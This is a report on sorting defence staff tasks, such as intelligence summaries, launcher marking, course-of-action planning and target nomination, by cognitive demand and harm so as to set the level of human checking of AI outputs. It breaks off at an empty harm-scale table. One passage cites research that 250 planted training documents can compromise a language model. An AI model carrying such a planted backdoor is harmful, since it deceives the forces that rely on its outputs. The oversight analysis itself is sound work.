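# Classifying Cognitive Tasks Before Deploying AI in Defence Operations

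## What is classified, and why before deployment

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for drafting, summarising, searching photographs and comparing plans, tasks that staff officers and analysts have traditionally done themselves. Classifying these cognitive tasks means sorting them before an AI tool enters service and deciding how closely a person must check the tool's output for each one.

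Suppose a headquarters has a new AI tool with access to its reports and imagery. Checking everything it produces would take up most of the time it saves, but if the staff check nothing, they will eventually act on a mistake, so somebody has to decide which outputs may go forward unchecked. This question already comes up in ordinary offices, where *7 ways to get the most out of AI* (Collins), an advice page in the British Army's magazine, describes AI as a tool "increasingly cropping up in workplaces across defence" and warns readers against treating it as the commanding officer. Decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally takes, are at the other end of the range. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, surveyed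 mostly American products of this kind, with advertised uses ranging from summarising news coverage to selecting artillery targets and forecasting the outcome of combat.

The rest of this report uses five tasks as examples: drafting a post-flight report, summarising a day's intelligence reports, marking possible missile launchers in satellite images, proposing courses of action to a commander, and nominating a target.

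### Four terms

A *task* is a piece of work with a stated input, a stated output and a known next user of that output, such as turning the crew's notes and the flight data into a post-flight report for the squadron operations officer. "Help with intelligence" does not qualify, because nobody could say when the work is finished or who will rely on it.

*Cognitive demand* is how much perception, memory, reasoning and judgement a task requires. Copying a take-off time from a log into a form demands little, while choosing where to cross a river from patchy reports about who holds the far bank demands a great deal. An undemanding task can still be dangerous, because one wrong digit in a copied grid reference can kill people.

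A *probabilistic output* is a likely answer that an AI system infers from data, so it can be wrong even when the system works as designed. For example, software might label a long shape on a satellite image as a missile launcher, with a score of 80%, when the shape is a crane lorry. This mistake can happen without any malfunction because lorries sometimes look like launchers from above.

*Human validation* means that a named person with the power to reject an AI output checks it against evidence before anyone uses it. For example, an imagery analyst might validate a list of forty launchers by opening the original photographs, comparing them with last week's, and removing a lorry wrongly listed as a launcher. An officer's signature on the list doesn't count as validation if the officer opened none of the images.

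### How three kinds of software go wrong

A conventional program applies rules that people wrote. A fuel-planning program, for example, calculates the fuel needed from an aircraft's weight, the distance and the wind, and gives the same result whenever the inputs are the same. It goes wrong when somebody enters the wrong weight, the code contains a bug, or the rules do not fit the situation, and an engineer can trace each of these errors. Expert systems, an older form of AI, applied this approach to matters of judgement by encoding a specialist's rules. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, such a system was certain only relative to its expert's view of the world, and it handled the uncertainty of war badly.

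Developers train an image classifier on labelled pictures rather than writing rules for what a launcher looks like. The classifier returns a label, usually with a score. It can mark a lorry as a launcher, or it can miss a real launcher, which is harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen to question. Performance may also drop when the terrain differs from that in the training images. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If trained on Houston, it would not necessarily perform well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. A score of 80% also does not by itself mean that eight in ten labels with that score are right. That depends on how well the scores are calibrated, which has to be measured.

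A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. In *AIs are only human*, John Harvey, a retired air marshal of the Royal Australian Air Force with a doctorate in computer science, lists the ways this fails. The model does not verify what it generates, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Its tone is equally assured whether it is right or wrong. It may give too little weight to the middle of a long input, or cite a real document that does not support the claim. In a summary of the day's intelligence reports, the error might be an invented sentence, an omitted report, or a true statement attributed to the wrong source. A commander who sees only the summary would read competent prose in each case.

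Some suppliers claim to have solved the problem of fabrication. The German armed forces use iFinder, a document-search tool with a chatbot, and its maker says the chatbot cannot fabricate because it draws on validated internal data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, argues that this is almost certainly false. Good source documents make true answers more likely, but the output is still a string of probable words and may depart even from the documents supplied. The paper also claims that language models have no model of the world at all. That is contested, but the argument about fabrication does not depend on it.

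These differences affect how a unit can check each system. Once it has tested a fuel program thoroughly, it can concentrate on the program's inputs. Testing a classifier or a language model gives a useful error rate but does not show whether a particular output is wrong.

### Why the task is the thing to classify

Classification applies to tasks rather than whole systems because the same language model can draft a leave form and summarise a threat. A clerk can fix a mistake in the form in ten minutes, but a mistake in the summary may send a patrol down the wrong road. Approving or refusing whole systems would be simpler, but it would not account for this difference in risk.

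Wood and colleagues argue that whether a system's use is permissible usually depends far more on the context and limits of that use than on the system itself. For example, the US Department of Defense built GAMECHANGER, an application based on a language model, to search its enormous body of policy documents. It mainly retrieves texts, and Wood and colleagues think this narrow use raises few concerns. Paraphrasing a rule is a separate task from finding it, even when the same person does both. A similar model that restates policy in its own words may replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning.

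The definition of a task also includes the next user, because the same tool can suit one user and not another. Probasco and colleagues argue that a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer could not responsibly go to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot omissions and fabrications, even though its input and output would be unchanged.

There is also a case for sorting by system, as Wood and colleagues do, because the type of software determines which errors to expect and some weaknesses follow a model into every task. They cite research in which as few as 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to compromise a language model, and they conclude that even mundane back-office use is risky. Labelling a task "administration" therefore does not make it safe, and the record of each task should name the system that will perform it. But approving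 a system does not remove the need to approve its uses. Official rules written for a class of system can also leave gaps. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

### Why the sorting comes before deployment

A headquarters should sort the tasks before it hands out the tool. If it waits for a few months' experience, people will already have arranged their work around the tool.

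Deploying AI may change staffing first. CSET notes in a 2026 report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to do targeting work with 20 people that had required 2,000 in 2003. The comparison does not show how many targets those 20 people could re-examine against the original evidence. If the corps later decided that an analyst must check every nomination, it would need analysts whose posts might no longer exist. More broadly, Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that AI redistributes thinking work across people, tools and processes, so that staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. Officers who no longer assemble the information themselves also have fewer chances to notice that some of it is missing.

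The habit of using a tool is harder to reverse than a posting order. Probasco and colleagues warn that an organisation may be tempted to use a tool for everything if it seems easy to use, and that assumptions about speed put commanders under pressure to do more with fewer people. They contrast this with the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a ship's gun for last-ditch defence. It can fire autonomously, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a protocol they all know.

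Contracts limit what a checker can do. The buyer's requirements largely determine whether a tool links each sentence of a summary to its source report, logs rejected outputs, or lets a unit switch off one function and keep the rest. A buyer who has already classified the tasks knows which of these features to demand. *Responsible by Design*, the report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, reached a compatible conclusion. Its core idea, as the Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes it, is that legal and ethical compliance must begin at the earliest stage of development and continue through the life of the system.

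CSET's 2026 report also contains the best argument for deploying tools before classifying their tasks. It recommends deploying decision-support tools in command centres during real operations, so that users work out good practice and engineers get feedback. Some errors appear only under real conditions, which seems a good reason to treat the first classification as provisional. It is a weaker reason to skip classification, because feedback is easier to interpret when somebody has written down beforehand what the tool is for and who will check it.

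### Pressure to adopt, and calls for limits

The time available for sorting may be short. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) is a letter of 10 June 2026 to everyone in the organisation from John Healey, as Secretary of State for Defence, and four other British defence leaders. They write that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its operational advantage, and they want the culture to move away from "scepticism and occasional use". A new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work on intelligence fusion and automated planning, among other things. The leaders also promise to encourage all personnel to use AI, write AI into civil servants' objectives, set out a future force mix under increased automation and seek a faster procurement model. These commitments concern the habits, posts and contracts that later become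 hard to change.

The signatories say that AI must be "applied responsibly and ethically". They promise to develop a legal and ethical framework, and to explore with the UK's AI Security Institute ways of evaluating any model quickly for any task. They list these measures alongside wider access but do not require them to come first.

Other sources start with limits on how AI may be used. CSET's summary of the 2025 report recommends that commanders set criteria for deployment based on context and risk. It says they should specify when, where and in what context a decision-support system may operate, and prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. The full report adds that deployment should be reversible, and compares the approach to the special instructions commanders already issue for other equipment. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In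 High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for written procedures that specify exactly how staff may use AI in decisions. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, focuses on how a force can preserve intellectual discipline when so much thinking is automated, and rejects speed as the central question.

The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. A headquarters that has sorted its tasks can let AI do the harmless ones at once and use its limited checking time on the rest, which is probably faster than arguing about the whole tool. However, CSET's criteria cover when a commander may switch a system on, not which of its outputs a person must then read.

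### Harvey's axes

In the second part of *AIs are only human*, Harvey suggests that a user should locate a task on several axes before using a language model for it.

- *Data to wisdom.* Radar returns are data, an identified aircraft is information, a joined-up picture of the threat is knowledge, and weighing that picture against political aims takes wisdom. Language models suit the lower end.
- *Level of war.* Tactical work often demands speed and tolerates messy data; strategic work demands audited assurance and accountability.
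- *Function.* Administration, logistics and operations differ in how far they can tolerate a fluent but fallible answer.
- *Chain.* The latitude for error narrows from the supply chain to the command chain, and again to the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

Harvey attaches no scores or thresholds to these axes. The placements below are illustrations and not his.

| Task | Data to wisdom | Level of war | Function | Chain |
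|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-flight report | Data to information | Tactical | Administration | Supply, if it lists faults; command, if it lists sightings |
| Daily intelligence summary | Information to knowledge | Operational | Operations | Command |
| Marking possible launchers | Data to information | Tactical | Operations | Kill, if a targeting cell receives the marks |
| Proposing courses of action | Knowledge to wisdom | Operational | Operations | Command |
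| Nominating a target | Information to knowledge | Tactical or operational | Operations | Kill |

The launcher row shows the main difficulty. It ranks as low as the post-flight report on the data-to-wisdom axis, but it sits beside target nomination on the chain axis. Harvey does not say how to weigh one axis against another, except at the far end of the kill chain, where he holds that a language model's output must not carry decisive weight in a targeting decision "whatever oversight surrounds it". His earlier article, *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*, lists target nomination among the areas where AI is most useful, because the volume of data overwhelms people. The two positions are consistent, since the article concerns AI in general and the later restriction concerns language models. But when data overwhelms people, they also struggle to check the output, so AI's usefulness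 for a task is a poor guide to how much checking the task needs.

The axes are most useful for describing tasks so that awkward combinations show up early. Harvey's *From aye, aye to AI* hints at the next stage by proposing to surround a language model with fixed rules that determine what it may assert, where authoritative data overrides it, and at which points a human must own the decision. Someone has to identify those decision points for each task.

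### The steps of the procedure

No armed force appears to have published a complete scheme for classifying cognitive tasks before deploying AI. The steps below draw on official rules and researchers' proposals, but the combination is original to this report.

1. List the tasks, each with its input, output and next user, and rate their cognitive demand.
2. Rate the harm that a wrong output could do.
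3. Measure how uncertain the AI's outputs are on each task.
4. Find out which human approvals military rules already require.
5. Assign each task a level of checking: AI not used, every output checked, a sample checked, or results monitored.
6. Organise checks that catch errors, and revise the classification as evidence comes in.

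## Listing the tasks and rating their cognitive demand

The procedure starts from a list of tasks, which most headquarters probably do not have. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, met this problem when trying to estimate how much of army officers' work AI could affect. According to SCSP's *AI Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, the US Army sorts its officers into 177 specialties but has no standard breakdown of the tasks within them. Despite its name, the Army Universal Task List covers missions for whole units, with measures for grading their performance.

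SCSP instead used a civilian list, the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, which describes 879 occupations in terms of 41 general work activities. The researchers found an equivalent occupation for 131 of the officer specialties, though 50 of these matches were only partial. Military urologists do much the same work as civilian ones, for example, but the closest civilian match for an army test and evaluation officer was a specialist in non-destructive testing. Infantry and field artillery officers had no civilian counterpart, so SCSP surveyed people who had served in those roles. It received 26 responses, all from unpaid volunteers found through LinkedIn.

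For each specialty, the researchers added up the scores of the activities that AI strongly affects and divided by the total for all activities. If a job has three activities with scores of 4, 2 and 1, and AI strongly affects only the second, the result is 2/7, or about 29%. The results ranged from 25% for infantry officers to 64% for family doctors, and about four in five specialties scored 40% or more. SCSP treats the combat figures as a hypothesis for further research, which seems right given the sample. Even the firmer figures are little help in deciding what to check, because the categories are so broad. For example, the O*NET activity "Analyzing data or information" covers both searching for missile launchers and counting spare tyres.

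### Finding the judgements that experts leave out

A headquarters therefore has to build its own list, usually by mapping how work passes from desk to desk. Stiles and Netessine (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a report from the Mack Institute at the Wharton School, warn that conventional process maps can miss the thinking involved in a task. Such maps record when somebody fills in a form or operates a machine. If an officer reads twelve documents, weighs them against each other and composes an answer in her head before typing it, the map shows only the typing, even though a language model would take over much of the work she did before it.

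*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of methods for uncovering those hidden steps through interviews and observation. In one common form, the interviewer asks an expert to recall a difficult real case, lays out its timeline, and stops at each point where the expert noticed something or made a choice. At each stop, the interviewer asks what the expert was looking at, what a beginner would have missed, and what would have changed the expert's mind. The interviewer also sits beside the expert on an ordinary shift, because people tend to describe the official procedure and then do something slightly different.

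An imagery analyst, for example, might first say that she looks for vehicles of the right length. When the interviewer takes her through a real case, she may add that she checks whether the ground is firm enough to launch from, whether the same vehicle was there last week, and whether there is a construction site nearby. Software that marks long shapes does only the first of these checks. If nobody has written down the other three, the unit may buy the software, move the analyst elsewhere, and lose checks it did not know she was making.

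Lanclos (2021), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by US Army officers, addresses a similar question by examining what drives helicopter pilots' mental workload. The army wants automation in its next generation of aircraft to prevent overload, and it can hardly choose what to automate without knowing what causes the workload.

Cognitive task analysis is slow and takes time from the people a unit can least spare. It makes sense to reserve the full version for tasks that depend mostly on an expert's judgement, and to use a ten-minute conversation for routine tasks such as handling a leave form.

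### One line for each task

The finished list should be short, with one line per task giving its input, its output, who uses the output next, and the time available. The time matters because it limits both how the staff do the task now and how long anyone could spend checking an AI's version. The entries below are illustrative, and a real unit would fill in its own.

| Task | Input | Output | Next user | Time available |
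|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-flight report | Crew's notes and flight data | Report in the squadron's format | Squadron operations officer | A few hours |
| Daily intelligence summary | The day's reports, perhaps 200 of them | Two pages of prose | Commander | Overnight |
| Marking possible launchers | New and earlier satellite images of one area | List of marked locations | Targeting cell | About an hour, since launchers move |
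| Proposing courses of action | Commander's intent, forces available, picture of the enemy | Several plans with their risks | Commander | Minutes to days |
| Nominating a target | Sightings, intelligence on the site, commander's priorities | Proposed target with supporting evidence | Officer who approves targets | Minutes to hours |

A former naval aviator told Stiles and Netessine that even routine flights bring a heavy administrative burden. Crews assemble data on weather, intelligence, personnel and the state of the aircraft before takeoff, and enter more for the post-flight report after landing.

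The fourth line is too broad. Planning an air strike in twenty minutes and planning a land campaign over several days have different inputs and need different people to check them, so they should be separate tasks. How finely to divide the tasks is a matter of judgement, but one workable rule is to split a line only when two versions of the task would need different checkers or very different amounts of checking time. Without some such rule, the list will run to thousands of lines and nobody will maintain it.

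Stiles and Netessine instead remove tasks that AI cannot do, such as carrying a data device out to a helicopter, before scoring the rest. They also suggest removing tasks whose difficulty varies too widely, such as analysing satellite images, where one batch may need a subtle human reading and the next may not. That is reasonable when the aim is to rank investments, but a headquarters deciding what to check can't drop image analysis so easily, since the analysts may get the software anyway. It would do better to list images of open desert and images of crowded ports as separate tasks.

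They recommend keeping finished assessments on secure networks, where teams with similar work and the right clearances can find them. This seems right for both purposes. A second squadron, for example, should not have to list its flying tasks from scratch.

### Levels of thinking and stages of work

Once the staff have listed the tasks, they can rate how demanding each one is. In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how operators run industrial plants, distinguished three levels of behaviour. At the *skill* level people rely on practised perception and movement with little conscious thought, as a pilot does when holding an aircraft steady. At the *rule* level they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored procedure, such as the checklist for an engine fire. At the *knowledge* level no stored procedure fits, so they have to reason from their understanding of how things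 work.

Missy Cummings, an American engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, added a fourth level, *expertise*, in 2014. Expertise is judgement built up over years, and it matters most when uncertainty is high. She considers skill-based tasks suitable for automation if the sensors are reliable, and rule-based tasks suitable if the rules are well tested. For knowledge-based tasks, computers can help organise and filter the data. For tasks that require expertise, she would have people lead and computers assist.

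These levels describe a person doing a task, so the same task can have a different level for different people. A new analyst may reason slowly about every shadow in an image that a veteran understands at a glance. Raters should therefore all picture the same person, and someone competent in the post is the sensible choice.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens classified automation by the stage of work a machine takes over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, or acting. Automation can be high at one stage and low at another. An air-defence system might collect and sort radar tracks with almost no human help but leave the decision to fire to a person. To choose a level for each stage, the three researchers first asked how automation would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the machine was and how serious the consequences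 of a wrong decision would be. They were more willing to accept high automation in gathering and analysing information than in making risky decisions.

The stages are useful for checking a product's description against what it does. A tool that ranks forty possible targets belongs to the decision stage, even if its maker calls it analysis, because a busy officer will start at the top of the list and may never reach the bottom.

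Both frameworks are ways of dividing work between people and machines, an analysis that UK defence rules require. Neither produces a numerical score, which a headquarters with three hundred tasks may want.

### Wharton's scheme

Stiles and Netessine's Relative Value Assessment scores each task on Cognitive Load and Impact, then plots one score against the other. It is meant to identify tasks that take a lot of mental effort but have low impact, since these are good early candidates for generative AI.

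Cognitive Load has two parts. *Reasoning complexity* is the number of obstacles a task presents or skills it needs. Analysts can estimate it from the training or certification required, the number of interdependent variables, or the opinion of the people who do the task. *Volume* is the amount of work the task involves, measured by repetitions per week, hours per cycle, documents to review, or frequency of rework. Analysts may substitute other measures if they use the same set for every task they compare.

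Impact also has two parts. One is how strongly the task affects the organisation's key performance indicators, such as cost, schedule and performance. The other is the risk of financial loss, delay, injury or a breach of regulations. Analysts estimate this risk from past successes and failures and from interviews.

In their worked case, Stiles and Netessine map naval aviators' work on a flight in five charts: operational planning on the day; checks of weather, official notices and maintenance; power calculations; final preparation with the crew briefing; and mission reporting. They score the pilots' tasks for complexity and volume and plot the results, then do the same for performance indicators and risk. Finally, they weight each variable, combine the parts, and plot Cognitive Load against Impact. The weights are meant to reflect a particular team's priorities, and analysts can set them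 by interviewing the people involved.

Tasks with high load and low impact fall in the top left of the chart. Stiles and Netessine warn against treating that quadrant as a yes-or-no threshold. Its boundaries move when the weights change, and budgets, existing technology and institutional inertia also affect whether a tool is worth introducing. They want leaders and the people downstream of the task to make the final decision.

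A small example with invented scores shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that raters score the post-flight report 2 out of 5 for complexity and 5 for volume, while proposing courses of action gets 5 for complexity and 2 for volume. With equal weights, both tasks have a Cognitive Load of 3.5. If complexity carries 70% of the weight, then:

- Post-flight report: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9
- Courses of action: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1

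Reversing the weights reverses the order of the two tasks. Neither order is wrong, because the tasks are demanding in different ways, but a single score hides that difference. A headquarters should record the scores for complexity and volume separately, because complexity determines how skilled the checkers must be and volume determines how many are needed. In this report, cognitive demand corresponds only to Wharton's reasoning complexity.

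Combining the parts of Impact into one rating causes a more serious problem. A task that matters greatly to the unit's indicators but can do little damage might score 5 and 1, while one that barely affects the indicators but could kill somebody might score 1 and 5. With equal weights, both average 3. Importance and danger may both be reasons to go slowly when choosing where to invest, but the decision about what a person must check depends on the danger, so danger needs its own rating. Any matrix that turns ratings into levels of checking also needs boundaries that don't move when a team changes its priorities.

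### Ratings for the five tasks

The ratings below use one five-point scale for demand and another for volume. They are illustrative judgements, and a unit should expect to revise them. The levels and stages come from the frameworks above.

| Task | Main level | Stage | Demand | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-flight report | Rule | Gather | 2 | 5 |
| Daily intelligence summary | Knowledge | Analyse | 4 | 3 |
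| Marking possible launchers | Skill, rising to expertise | Gather and analyse | 3 | 5 |
| Proposing courses of action | Expertise | Decide | 5 | 2 |
| Nominating a target | Rule and expertise | Decide | 4 | 3 |

Filling in the report after an ordinary flight gets a 2 because the crew follows a format. The intelligence summary rates higher than its clerical appearance suggests. Shortening text is easy, but the writer also has to decide which of 200 reports the commander can do without and whether two reports that agree come from separate sources.

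Marking launchers is the hardest of the five tasks to rate. A trained analyst dismisses most vehicles in a second or two, which is skill-based behaviour in Rasmussen's sense. A decoy, or a launcher under netting, may take an hour and require a colleague's opinion. The rating of 3 is a compromise between these two jobs, which is another reason to split the line.

Target nomination gets a 4 because established procedure specifies what evidence the file must contain, but the officer still has to judge whether that evidence is good enough. Proposing courses of action gets a 5 because the planner must combine fuel, timing, weapons, terrain and a thinking enemy, and cannot get the answer by following a format.

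Raters will disagree about some tasks. There is no established method for settling these disagreements in a military task list, but ordinary rating practice suggests a few rules. At least three people should rate each task separately before discussing it: someone who does the task, someone who uses its output, and someone from outside the unit. Otherwise, the others tend to adopt the most senior person's rating. Each rater should also write down the case they had in mind.

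That note often explains the disagreement. Suppose two analysts rate launcher-marking at 2 and 5. If one was picturing open desert and the other a port full of cranes, both may be right, and the average of 3.5 fits neither place. The unit should then split the task by setting. If the raters were picturing the same case and still disagree, the unit should record the range and plan for the higher figure, because an overqualified checker is a smaller problem than one who cannot follow the output.

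With a long list, a headquarters can also test whether its raters are using the scale in the same way. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure for two raters, and corrects their agreement for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters give the same grade to 70 of 100 tasks, and chance alone would have produced 40 matches, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance. A figure that low suggests the grades need clearer definitions before anyone relies on them. The calculation would be meaningless with only five tasks.

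### Does harder thinking belong with people?

The US Air Force has produced some evidence against the assumption that AI should take the tasks rated 2 for demand and staff should keep those rated 5. SCSP's method assumes something similar, since it counts an activity as unaffected when it is too complex for current AI.

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Developers built tools to help battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The experimenters had already divided up the work, and each sprint concentrated on one decision function. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first sprint, held in April, whose scenarios followed an official framework called the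 Transformational Model.

The second sprint involved choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), software that developers had worked on for two weeks produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with similar accuracy. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

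Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that led the experiments, was more reserved. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the machine produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. He added that the machine's options were not necessarily viable. He gave the example of a plan that pairs an infrared-guided weapon with a target under cloud, where the weapon's sensor would not work properly. He expected that people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

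The third sprint covered full courses of action, which score 5 in the table. Seven teams, six of them from industry, took part alongside American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated coalition battle. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the software generated courses of action in under a minute, taking into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. The best tool's plans were 97% viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable.

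Press reports differ on which percentage refers to speed and which to viability, so the Air Force's wording is the one to use. The Air Force describes the machines as "up to 90% faster than traditional methods", but a cut from 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95%, so the 90% presumably comes from a different comparison.

The result is limited evidence for several reasons. It compares the best tool, at 97%, with typical human performance, at 48%. Henley does not report the number of trials, who judged viability, or how they judged it. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers simulated it by hand, announcing airfield closures and delays. Weather caused the error that Claude described after the second sprint. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which is favourable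 but sounds less finished than 97%. The account also comes from a public affairs office and describes initial results.

The human figure is also less bad than it looks, because a commander needs only one good plan. If a staff offers three options and each has an independent 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86%. The true figure could well be lower, since options from the same staff are not independent and one false belief about the enemy can spoil all of them. But only a very strong correlation between the options would bring it down to 48%.

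Even after these deductions, it looks unsafe to assume that demanding tasks belong with people. Much of what makes air planning hard for a person is keeping a dozen constraints in mind at once under time pressure, and computers are good at that. Accounting for cloud over the target is simple for an experienced planner but was apparently hard for the software that failed to do it. Stiles and Netessine call this unevenness in generative AI's abilities the "jagged frontier", a phrase from earlier research on office workers. They note that it is often difficult to determine what generative AI can do on a given process before testing it. Both sprints used hastily built 2025 software, so they also likely understate what current tools can do.

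Giving AI every task that scores 5 would be just as unsafe. The experiments covered a narrow set of functions in simulation, and the participants faced no real consequences. The experiments do show that a high demand rating alone is not enough reason to keep AI away from a task. To make that decision, a headquarters needs a measured error rate and a judgement of the harm an error could do.

### What demand does predict

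The demand rating is still useful, first because it predicts who can do the checking. Almost anyone who was on the aircraft can correct the post-flight report, but a checker will only notice that an infrared weapon won't work through cloud if they know the weapon and think of the weather.

Checkers are also less likely to agree about the results of more demanding tasks. A better image of a marked location can settle whether the vehicle there was a launcher. But two experienced planners may disagree about whether a course of action is sound, and if the commander chooses another plan, no one will find out who was right. Error rates for the most demanding tasks are therefore harder to measure, as well as harder to interpret. A figure such as "97% viable" depends on whose opinion of viability the testers used.

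Cognitive demand is less closely linked to how long a check takes. Parts of a demanding output may be quick to test. A conventional program can confirm that the aircraft in a plan have enough fuel and that their timings fit together, which leaves the planner free to consider how the enemy might respond. An output that took little thought can still take a long time to check if the evidence is scattered or the likely error is an omission. The next table separates the two kinds of check.

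| Task | Checking what is there | Finding what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Post-flight report | Read it against the crew's notes | Ask the crew what else happened |
| Daily intelligence summary | Open the source of each sentence | Read the day's reports |
| Marking possible launchers | Open each marked image | Search the unmarked images |
| Proposing courses of action | Test fuel, range and timing, then judge the plan | Do the planning again |
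| Nominating a target | Re-examine the evidence cited | Look for contrary evidence, including reports the tool never saw |

For four of the five tasks, a full search for omissions means repeating much of the original work. The post-flight report is the exception because the crew remember the flight. A headquarters that promises to check everything should state which column it means, since most people who say they have checked an output have done only the check described in the middle column.

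Checking takes longer as the volume of output grows. In the second DASH sprint, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 for each problem. If a planner spent one minute on each solution, checking a single vendor's hour of output would take more than 100 hours. Nobody would do this, so the software, or some other filter, would choose the few options that a person saw. That selection is a separate task and needs its own line on the list.

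Planners also need to check short lists from good tools. Suppose a tool offers ten courses of action and each has a 97% chance of being viable, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are viable is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one list in four would contain at least one that is not. A planner who has seen three sound lists in a row may check the next one less carefully.

### Chat tools whose uses nobody lists in advance

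The procedure so far depends on knowing in advance what the AI is for. This is possible with software that marks launchers, but not with a general chatbot, because its users decide its purpose each time they type.

The largest military example is GenAI.mil, a platform that the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched in 2025 with Google's Gemini models. Users can chat with the models, upload files and ask questions about them, search the web and run longer research jobs. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports official figures from May 2026 of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user. According to The War Zone, a senior Pentagon official said in 2025 that fewer than 50,000 out of 3 million people were using some form of AI in their jobs. The two counts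 may define a user differently, but on any definition use has grown too fast for anyone to have interviewed people about each new use first.

Staff also build their own tools. AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, describes a platform that ranks a ship's maintenance jobs by urgency, which its makers built in under six weeks with free tools available to government personnel. It lets a commander quickly see which jobs need attention. Someone listing the tasks in advance might have written "summarise maintenance records" and missed that the tool would influence which repairs come first.

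Stiles and Netessine quote Glenn Parham, who led work on generative AI at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, as saying that the only way to build a reliable inventory is to analyse chatbot logs and group similar uses together. An analyst might find that 30% of a brigade's prompts concern performance reviews, 20% concern travel claims, and a small cluster are requests to convert grid references from one format to another. Parham argues that logs show how the workforce uses the tools, rather than what leadership thinks the person compiling the inventory wants to hear.

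Logs are a better starting point than a list from leaders, but they also have gaps. They are available only after people have used the outputs. Rare uses can be lost in large clusters even when they are important, and one officer asking whether a building looks like a command post matters more than ten thousand travel claims. The most awkward gap is that logs usually don't show who uses the output next. The same paragraph about a bridge might go into a training handout or a movement order. Analysts could group the logs into clusters, then interview a few people from each about where the text went. This would be a smaller, more manageable form of cognitive task analysis.

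Stiles and Netessine point out that a satellite image of a field may need no classification by itself, but can become highly classified when combined with a date, a location and details of the satellite's orbit. A user who asks a chatbot to combine several harmless uploaded files may create a sensitive document without noticing. This would look like routine summarising on the task list unless the entry recorded which files were used.

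Until the logs have been through such a process, a headquarters can give the chatbot its own line in the task list, such as "unlisted use", with a cautious default. The person who typed the prompt could use the answer for private reading or a first draft, but would have to check it against its sources before sending it to anyone else. Some uses, such as supplying facts for a target file, would stay off limits until they had their own line. This default treats a birthday message like a threat assessment, and people will ignore a rule that usually seems unnecessary, so it makes sense to work through the most common clusters in the logs quickly and give the harmless ones their own lines.

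## Rating the harm an error could do

A task's cognitive demand shows who could check an AI output, but not how much a mistake would matter. Each task on the list therefore also needs a *harm rating*, which grades the worst credible result of a wrong output. The rating doesn't include how often the AI is wrong, which a unit has to measure separately.

The word "credible" needs a clear limit, because even a misspelt name on a leave form can be linked to a lost war if enough unlikely steps are allowed. One workable test is to write down each step from the wrong output to the harm and ask whether the unit routinely does it. A targeting cell routinely acts on marked images, so a lorry wrongly marked as a launcher can credibly lead to a strike that kills its driver.

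### Five questions about a wrong output

A rater can find the worst credible result by asking five questions.

- *What relies on it?* The rater follows the output through every later step, up to the last decision it could influence. A wrong mark on an image might affect one target file, while a wrong sentence in a summary might reach the commander, the planners and the next day's summary.
- *How bad is the result?* It could be an hour of rework, a broken vehicle, an injury or a death.
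- *How many people does it affect?* A plan for one aircraft puts its crew at risk, and a plan for a brigade puts thousands of people at risk.
- *Would anyone notice in time?* An officer will spot the wrong dates on her own leave form, but nobody sees a launcher that the software failed to mark.
- *Could anyone undo it?* Staff can reissue a form or recall a convoy, but they cannot recall a bomb that has landed.

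Raters should ask these questions separately about false statements and omissions, then keep the answer that indicates greater harm. The scale below is an unofficial synthesis.

| Harm rating | Worst credible result |
|---|---|
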